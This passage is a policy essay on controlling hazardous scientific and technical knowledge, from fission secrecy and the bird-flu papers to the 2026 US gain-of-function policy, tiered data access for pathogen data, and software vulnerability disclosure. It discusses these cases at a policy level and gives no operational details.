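There is a similar dispute about gun files. *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls New York's law unconstitutional. It warns that the exception for a reasonable belief may not protect someone who possesses a file and intends to share it, which could deter journalists and researchers. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, from Everytown Law, a gun-control group that filed a brief in the New Jersey case, argues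 that printable gun code is functional and therefore falls outside the First Amendment.

Everytown's reply works fairly well for a file that goes straight into a printer, but badly for a written method, which does nothing until somebody reads, understands and decides to follow it. Most hazardous technical knowledge is closer to the written method, so a final victory for New Jersey would not necessarily help a government suppress a paper about a pathogen.

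Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and its human rights law allows proportionate limits on expression to protect national security. These limits can still seriously affect research. In 2008 police held Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate at the University of Nottingham, for nearly a week over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded from a US government website to research terrorism. They never charged him, and later paid £20,000 in compensation.

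### Enforcement and effect

Nobody knows how much hazardous knowledge export law has kept from weapons programmes, because the conversations it prevented cannot be counted. Its side effects are easier to see. After the Norwegian microscope case, the professor's university began sending applications to its head of security, and one Norwegian biologist reported that a colleague had waited nearly a year for a licence to hire a Chinese researcher. The research centre NORCE stopped hiring from Iran, China, Russia and other listed countries, and the professor's acquittal did not reverse any of these changes.

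Prosecutions under 842(p) seem rare. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist whose website carried bomb-making information, pleaded guilty and received a year in prison in 2003. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who had told an undercover agent and others how to make explosives, received 30 months in 2020. British prosecutors use section 58 more often, and the outcome depends heavily on the defendant's excuse for having the material. In 2017 a jury acquitted Josh Walker, a student who had kept part of *The Anarchist Cookbook* after using it in a university role-playing game. In 2021 another jury convicted Ben John, a student with a large collection of far-right material, of possessing a version of the same book.

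*The Anarchist Cookbook* has been in print since 1971, so jailing one reader under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 does almost nothing to limit its spread. Section 58 may still help police arrest people who are planning something worse, but nobody has measured how many attacks it has prevented. *Hit Man*, the manual in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, also remained available after its publisher promised to stop selling it, because people had put the text online.

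The gun-file laws have led Defense Distributed to screen its customers and refuse to send files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. But people can get files elsewhere, and no data shows whether the laws have reduced the number of printed guns. According to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, the number of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and reported to the federal government rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't separate printed guns from guns built from kits, which law enforcement officials say are far more common.

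Some state and local governments are now also targeting equipment and materials. New York will require 3D printers to block gun parts if a working group finds this technically feasible, and California passed a law on such blocking technology in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) reports that San Francisco and California's attorney general sued Gatalog, an online library of gun files, in February. In October, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers.

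## Holding back or editing publication

Export and criminal laws leave most publishing decisions to researchers, journals and funders, who between them have five choices.

| Choice | Argument for it | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't do the work | There is nothing to leak | The benefits are lost too, and somebody else may do it |
| Do it but don't publish | The team and people it trusts can still use the result | Nobody else can check it, and a rival may get the credit |
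| Delay | Defenders get a head start | The time is wasted unless someone uses it |
| Remove details | Readers get the warning without the method | Other scientists can't repeat the work |
| Publish in full | Anyone can check it and build on it, including defenders | Nobody can take it back |

Scientists have sometimes agreed not to do certain research. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. They were worried about laboratory accidents, and the pause was easier to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria. These microbes would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules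 of life and might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one yet, so scientists give up little by agreeing now.

### Fission papers, 1939–41

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, tried to persuade other physicists to withhold findings on nuclear fission before anyone had shown that a chain reaction was possible. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, suggesting that they not publish some results. Joliot's team published anyway in March, reporting that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues then cabled a more detailed plan. Physicists would submit their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, and the journals would hold them back. Most of the American and British physicists involved were receptive, and the editors of the main journals agreed.

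Joliot cabled in April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. Quist blames the failure on "communication difficulties" with Joliot and on disagreement among the Americans, but Joliot's cable was a polite refusal. Later that month the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a new kind of explosive.

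Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld a paper of his own. The US government's uranium committee didn't want to control information, and at its April meeting an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June the National Research Council set up a committee to do so. The physicist Gregory Breit ran its uranium section, which read fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print these papers with their original dates, so authors did not lose credit by cooperating. The war had also made the danger much easier to believe. Even so, the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley in June announcing element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British physicists complained.

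Quist thinks the most important paper withheld was one reporting that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it an excellent material for slowing them down in a reactor. The Americans used graphite in their reactors. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American paper would have given them reason to check their result. This is probably the best case on record for withholding a finding, though secrecy may not be the only reason the Germans gave up on graphite. At least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and pure graphite would have been expensive. The Americans also couldn't have planned on their rivals making a mistake.

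Breit's committee also held back a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on making plutonium in a reactor, which appeared in 1946.

The physicists had not thought about how the lack of papers would look. The Soviet physicist Flyorov went to a library in Voronezh to look for reactions to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found none, and wrote to Stalin about the names missing from the journals. A committee could avoid such a gap by letting harmless papers through, but the leading scientists would have to keep writing them while they worked on a bomb.

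### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

University researchers began publishing serious work on encryption in the mid-1970s, in a field that the National Security Agency (NSA) had nearly monopolized. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming conference might break export law, but the conference went ahead. After the outcry over the secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device, the agency's director, Bobby Inman, tried to persuade researchers to restrict publication voluntarily.

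The American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980 at the NSA's request. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, or ask the author not to publish, and a committee that included outsiders would consider disputes. Authors remained free to ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm.

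There was a decent argument for voluntary NSA review of cryptography papers, since the agency knew which ideas mattered and couldn't publish a list of them. But its job also included reading other people's messages, so it had an interest in keeping public encryption weak. An author couldn't tell whether a request came from concern about American codes or from a wish to keep breaking foreign ones. Many researchers cooperated partly because they expected Congress to make review compulsory if they didn't.

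In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer passed the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented a version at a conference the next year. The review scheme seems to have faded after that without anyone formally ending it, and in the 1990s the government relied on the export rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court.

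### The journal editors' statement of 2003

After the anthrax letters of 2001, biologists had to choose between regulating themselves and waiting for a law. In February 2003, a group of 32 editors and scientists published a statement in several leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*. They accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, in which case the authors should change the paper or the journal should reject it. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a study for the US Congress, note that the editors took this step while the government was considering its own rules.

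In 2005 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper for some weeks, discussed it with officials and then published it, partly because the dairy industry needed to know about the weakness.

Few journals followed the 2003 statement with written policies of their own. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals for a study published in 2011, under 8% of those that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers, and about 6% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. Dangerous papers may be rare, or editors may not have been recognizing them, but the survey doesn't show which.

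### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people known to have caught it. It does not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Two teams with American government funding investigated, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier his to *Science*.

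The US biosecurity advisory board reviewed the manuscripts in October 2011 and decided that full publication would do more harm than good. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and it urged the government to set up a secure way to give those details to scientists who needed them. HHS endorsed the advice in December. HHS had no power over either journal, but both held the papers during the debate. In January, prominent flu researchers, including both teams, announced a pause in this kind of experiment that was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

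The World Health Organization (WHO) gathered a small group of flu and public health experts in February 2012, who favoured publishing everything after a campaign to explain the work to the public. At the end of March the American board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's revised paper.

The board said it had seen new data and heard a classified briefing. The revised papers also made the viruses seem less dangerous. Kawaoka's hybrid had killed no ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less well than ordinary seasonal flu. Some scientists hoped publication would help health workers watch for the dangerous mutations in wild birds, though others doubted that surveillance was good enough. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained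 that a flawed review had produced a flawed decision. The public can't fully judge the decision, because some of the evidence was secret and the board never said how much weight it gave each factor.

The Dutch government also insisted that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of controlled technology and required a licence. Fouchier first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and received it in late April. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

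*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why nobody could redact them

Cutting the paragraphs would have been easy, but nobody had a system for getting them to the people who needed them. Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, and then trust those laboratories to keep the paragraphs secret.

American export law made it harder to share details that a journal had deliberately left out. The law's exemption for published research doesn't clearly cover such details, so an American scientist might have needed a licence to send them to a colleague abroad. Classification would not have helped with a manuscript from a Dutch laboratory.

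Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that supply flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. The WHO experts feared that if laboratories in those countries couldn't read the results, their governments might stop sending samples, which would weaken the world's early warning system for flu.

Much of the information was already public. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw either paper, and newspapers had since reported that it could be done. Redaction would have protected the design, which Gottron and Shea say would still have taken additional knowledge and skill to use. Withholding the design would have offered some protection against an amateur, but not much against a good virologist.

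After the affair, the editors of *Nature* announced that they would not consider cutting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. Their own commissioned assessment had favoured publishing in full. Leaving something out still works when the omission is small and the author chooses it, as with the botulinum strain of 2013.

The US government shifted its attention to earlier stages of research. In 2012, it ordered agencies to review the research they were funding. From 2014 to 2017, it paused funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses, and it then introduced extra review for research that might create a pandemic pathogen.

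### Staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. It published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, because it worried that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI meant the delay to give researchers time to study misuse and work on detecting machine-written text.

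OpenAI had withheld the full-sized GPT-2 model but published the method behind it. In August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in rented computing to reproduce. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which critics took as proof that the danger had been exaggerated. The delay may have helped, but nobody could show that either, and there had been little misuse to measure.

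OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private instead of releasing them in stages. From 2020 it sold access to the model, which earned it money and let it monitor customers and cut them off. It did not publish a language model's weights again until August 2025.

### The US policy of July 2026

The current American rules for biology apply mostly before an experiment begins. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and made public on 28 July, replaces the earlier policies on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. It mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously damage society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one, as scientists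 did with the 1918 flu virus in 2005. A footnote adds mirror organisms.

| Kind of research | Federal money |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if an independent board finds that it isn't the dangerous kind |
| Research in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or people of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution |

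A scientist who wants federal money goes through these steps:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might be, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work on the permitted side of the line.
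4. A single national board reviews these and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides, and the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year.

Scientists whose permitted work unexpectedly turns into a banned kind of research must stop and report it within 24 hours. They and their institutions can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years, even for failing to notice the change. Institutions that take federal money must also report risky projects paid for by others, but laboratories that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules.

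Under the policy, an information hazard can count among the serious consequences that make research dangerous, and a safety plan can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. But the policy's instructions for publication are mild. If a journal asks authors to flag covered research, they must describe their precautions, any conditions the funder attached, and the state of the review. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The policy doesn't require government approval of papers.

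Purely computational work gets even more freedom. A scientist may build software, or use it to design new forms of biological agents, so long as no country, institution or person of concern is involved. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. For work that stays computational, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology meets AI. This line is easy to enforce because making an agent takes a laboratory and a grant, while designing one takes a computer. But it leaves the design file, which is the easiest part of the work to copy, outside the ban. If software gets good enough that designs usually work, the exemption will seem inconsistent with the policy's concern about information hazards.

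### The dispute over the policy

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to be worth doing, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for them. HHS also defends replacing a list of pathogens with a judgment about consequences, which makes sense because a list can't include an agent that nobody has made yet. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting risky work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, a future board wouldn't have to argue about redacting such a paper, at least when the research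 had American funding.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected within a day. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad, the penalties high and the line between banned and reviewable research ambiguous, and warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, lends some support to the last point. It found that modifying possible pandemic pathogens had taught scientists about how pathogens infect people and spread. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

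The complaint that the policy is ambiguous is hard to rebut. Research is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and reviewable if it "could potentially" lead to one. Scientists must classify their own work correctly or risk losing federal money for five years. The definitions add to the confusion by describing the safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" potential dangerous gain-of-function research, although the policy allows such research after review. A cautious university will probably discourage its staff from any work close to the banned category.

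Clearer guidance may fix some of this. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still told institutions to keep watching for the guidance. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay paused until it has its own rules, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). There are 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. That share is surprising for a list of research that might start a catastrophe, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

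### Preprints, other journals and other countries

The policy's advice to journals does little about preprints, the drafts that scientists post online before journal review. In October 2022 a team at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus it had made. The university's safety committee had approved the work. Officials at the NIH institute that had helped fund the team said they learned of the experiment from the preprint and the news coverage, by which time anyone could download the paper. Preprint servers screen for dangerous material, but they handle many papers and usually post them within days.

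When one journal rejects a paper, another may publish it. News emerged in 2017 that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, with money from an American drug company. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after a committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee may have been right, but authors can try several journals and need only one to accept, so the decision falls to the most optimistic editor, as in the unilateralist's curse.

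National rules have the same weakness. A few months after the flu researchers ended their pause in January 2013, a team in Harbin, China, published a study in *Science* of many hybrids of bird flu and human flu that it had made in the laboratory. Some Western scientists called the work irresponsible, but no American funder could have stopped it. The 2026 policy forbids federal support for research in countries of concern, which keeps American money out of such projects but also removes any influence over them that the funding would have given.

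## Sharing with vetted users only

The plan to redact the bird flu papers failed in 2012 partly because nobody had a way to get the missing paragraphs to the scientists who needed them. Access control is meant to provide one by having the owner of hazardous information publish what seems safe, hold back the rest, and let people apply to see it. Medical researchers have long shared patients' genetic data this way to protect privacy, and biosecurity experts have copied much of their system.

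A complete scheme has six steps:

1. Sort the material by hazard. Most of it usually needs no protection.
2. Set conditions for each level. A summary might be open to everyone, while working software needs a committee's approval. Specialists call this tiered access.
3. Verify who the users are, where they work and why they want the material.
4. Bind them by agreement. NIH's contract for genetic data includes the researcher's institution as well as the researcher, which gives a university a reason to watch its own staff.
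5. Log what people do with the material.
6. Plan for release, so that the restriction ends when the danger does.

Governments restrict hazardous technical knowledge to vetted users mainly by classifying documents. But access control does not require a statute or security clearances, so a company or journal can set it up on its own and admit foreign scientists.

### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous genes, such as those for toxins. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether open-source AI tools could redesign a toxin to get past these checks. They generated thousands of altered versions of ricin on a computer, and two large DNA suppliers ran these through their screening software. Up to 100% got through, according to Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape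 DNA Screens*.

The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* recounts that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council told Horvitz at the workshop that he probably shouldn't distribute the study. The researchers then had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that they might as well include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is a sensible way to judge how much someone would learn from the study, but it doesn't assess what they would do with that knowledge.

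The group spent ten months working confidentially with DNA suppliers, software developers and biosecurity organizations on a fix. It tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, as Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) reports. After the fix, each version of the software missed only a few percent of the dangerous sequences, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

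*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it left out details that the team wanted to keep from attackers but that others needed to reproduce the work. Horvitz proposed leaving the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, and letting scientists apply for access. *Science* agreed and published the paper on 2 October 2025. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that, to the team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

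The scheme follows most of the six steps. The team sorted its data and code into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and a trusted successor would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, because the material has to be kept secret for longer than most research grants last.

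Microsoft doesn't mention monitoring what users do with the files, so the scheme seems to depend mainly on the vetting and the contract. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published figures on requests granted or refused. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how strict the committee is or how long an honest applicant waits.

The arrangement keeps the sequences secret from everyone the committee hasn't approved, so it is only partly the alternative to secrecy that Horvitz presents it as. Anyone can still read that the weakness existed, roughly how it worked and that suppliers have fixed it, while IBBIS holds the design layer. Because the team used open-source tools, a skilled group could probably rebuild much of what IBBIS holds, so the restriction mostly hinders people who couldn't do the work themselves.

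The team used the scheme again in July 2026, making the supplementary data for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) available only through IBBIS. The paper reports a harder test of the four patched programs. Two did well without further changes, and updated versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and evade the patched software. If so, the original danger was smaller than it looked. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve, so IBBIS may not be able to declassify the material soon.

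### Five levels of pathogen data

The Paraphrase scheme protects the results of one project. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for any measurements that could be used to train an AI model to design dangerous viruses. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main conditions |
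| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware security keys, hidden marks in the data |
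| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of the intended use, inside a secured system |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, inside a secured system with the closest monitoring |

The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open, and the rules would cover only new data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that removing information already on the internet would probably fail and would hurt public health systems that rely on it. Most of the data for training future models doesn't exist yet, so its producers can still decide how to release it.

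The proposal rests on the assumption that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain a particular ability. Early tests in which developers left viral data out of training support this, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If models can predict dangerous properties from ordinary sequences, restricting access to the special measurements will achieve much less, and the levels will need revision.

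Many scientists support data controls, but not necessarily these five levels. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstates this by reporting that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework itself.

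Under the proposal, the lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting any, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying projects itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, had already asked Congress for a narrow government framework of data controls when she testified in December 2025 (Pannu 2025).

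The guaranteed deadline is a response to experience with genetic data. NIH committees can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are nearly impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also criticize existing American policy for making scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of the restricted levels use the same phrase. They want the board to replace such phrases with specific virus families, types of data and quantities, and until it does, their proposal will have the same fault.

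### How a trusted research environment works

For the top two levels, the researcher would work inside a trusted research environment, a secured computer system where vetted researchers analyse data they can't take away. Health researchers already use several, including OpenSAFELY, which lets them study the medical records of patients in England.

Typically, a researcher proposes a project, and the operator approves the project, the person and the institution. The researcher then sends code to the data instead of downloading the data. The code runs on an isolated machine with tightly controlled software. When it finishes, a person checks the output and releases only what is safe, such as a table of averages. Some operators also keep a public log of every job. Practitioners summarize these principles as the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

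For pathogen data, the checker would also look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions. Trained AI models are a harder problem because their weights can contain much of what they learned from the data, so letting a researcher export them could defeat the purpose of restricting access. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid the export of raw weights trained on the most hazardous material. They concede that such a system would need a great deal of computing power, and that the health examples don't show it can handle large-scale AI training. They want Congress to help pay for one that small laboratories could use.

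A trusted research environment works well for large datasets because nobody can memorize a million measurements, but it is much less useful for protecting a short idea. A researcher who learns inside the system that one particular change makes a virus spread better can remember that fact after leaving, and no check on exported results will prevent this.

Other controls monitor how people use the material. Software can flag someone who downloads unusual amounts of data in the last week of a job. Hidden marks can trace a leaked copy to its source, and fake records can trigger an alert when someone opens them. Several of these methods aren't ready. Hidden marks may not survive editing, somebody might plant one to frame an innocent laboratory, and fake records could end up in legitimate research.

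### Would it have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raises the most serious practical objection, which is that controls could delay urgent research. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

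Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and proposed lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". They suggest that expert panels could make the decision. The blog post supports the framework overall but expresses doubt that a panel could act in time. In January 2020, a panel would have had to judge an unfamiliar virus before anyone knew how far it would spread, and perhaps before the experts had met.

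The delay might have been small at the lowest restricted level. During the pandemic, scientists shared millions of coronavirus genomes through GISAID, a database that requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Some complained that GISAID had cut off their access without a good explanation, but registration didn't prevent sharing on a huge scale. Having to get each use approved, as at the higher levels, would have been a much bigger obstacle.

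The exemption for "pathogens causing" an outbreak also doesn't clearly cover their relatives. Vaccine designers in 2020 relied on years of research into related coronaviruses that weren't causing the outbreak. A rule could instead lift restrictions automatically for a whole virus family as soon as health authorities reported an unexplained cluster of cases. This would be faster than a panel and would cover related viruses, but a false alarm would release the data permanently.

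### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

The Paraphrase team borrowed its approach from computer security, where people who find flaws have argued for decades about whom to tell. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after a set delay. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch and users time to install it. If several makers share the flaw or one doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may step in.

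| Organization | Usual deadline |
| --- | --- |
| CERT Coordination Center | 45 days after the first attempt to contact the maker |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days to fix the flaw, plus 30 days for users to install a patch that arrives in time |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days |

The deadline exists because makers used to ignore private reports. A maker has a reason to hurry if the finder will publish on day 90 whatever happens. But publishing before a slow maker has fixed the flaw can expose its users, so most organizations allow exceptions. Project Zero gives makers only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

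The comparison with DNA screening is imperfect, because a patch to screening software protects the public only if every supplier installs it. Otherwise, an attacker can order from a supplier that hasn't. James Diggans, who chairs the industry's main association, said on Microsoft's podcast that it has just over 40 members in 10 countries.

AI puts pressure on the deadlines both before and after a patch is released. A long delay is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. At the rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year measured for one private collection, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days is about 1.4%. If AI made rediscovery 50 times as frequent (an invented figure), the chance would be about 50%. Once a patch is released, users need to install it before attackers work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and AI speeds up that comparison. The security company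 Mandiant calculated that the average time from patch to attack had already fallen from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

These are arguments for shorter deadlines, but the people who write the patches are overloaded. When Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The small team behind curl, a program that transfers data in billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones written by AI. AI can also write patches, and in an American government contest in 2025, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. But somebody still has to check that a patch doesn't break anything, and hospitals and factories can't restart their machines every day. Anthropic's response was to give Mythos first to selected companies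 and maintainers of important software, which applies vetted access to the tool that finds the flaws. (Weaknesses that AI finds in encryption itself can take years to repair, so a 90-day deadline hardly fits them.)

### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report security flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw before a patch exists, and they may not share unpublished details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

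The official purpose is to get flaws fixed faster. But two days is rarely enough to write a patch, so the government learns of many flaws while they can still be exploited. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares reports of flaws with bodies including China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, to the volunteers who maintained it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the government promptly.

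Western governments also keep some flaws for spying. American agencies have a process for deciding which of the flaws they hold to disclose, but no general law makes private researchers hand over theirs. The European Union moved a little closer to China's approach in September 2026, when it began requiring manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours. The requirement covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives governments far fewer new flaws to exploit.

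### Who is left out, and what happens after a leak

Vetting favours people with a recognized employer. FaceBase, a database on the development of the face, follows NIH rules that let only permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher request controlled data. Postdocs and graduate students can use the data only under an approved supervisor. A student whose supervisor isn't interested can't get access, and neither can a capable amateur. Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled data, whatever the individual scientist's record.

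The same problem would arise with AI tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter access for riskier tools, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that the plan tries to balance security against fair access. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) urges proportionate controls because the same tools are used in vaccine development and precision medicine. Attackers also appear to be rare. Diggans, who also runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, told NPR in the story carried by Michigan Public that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Suppliers may have missed others, but vetting burdens many honest people to stop very few dangerous ones.

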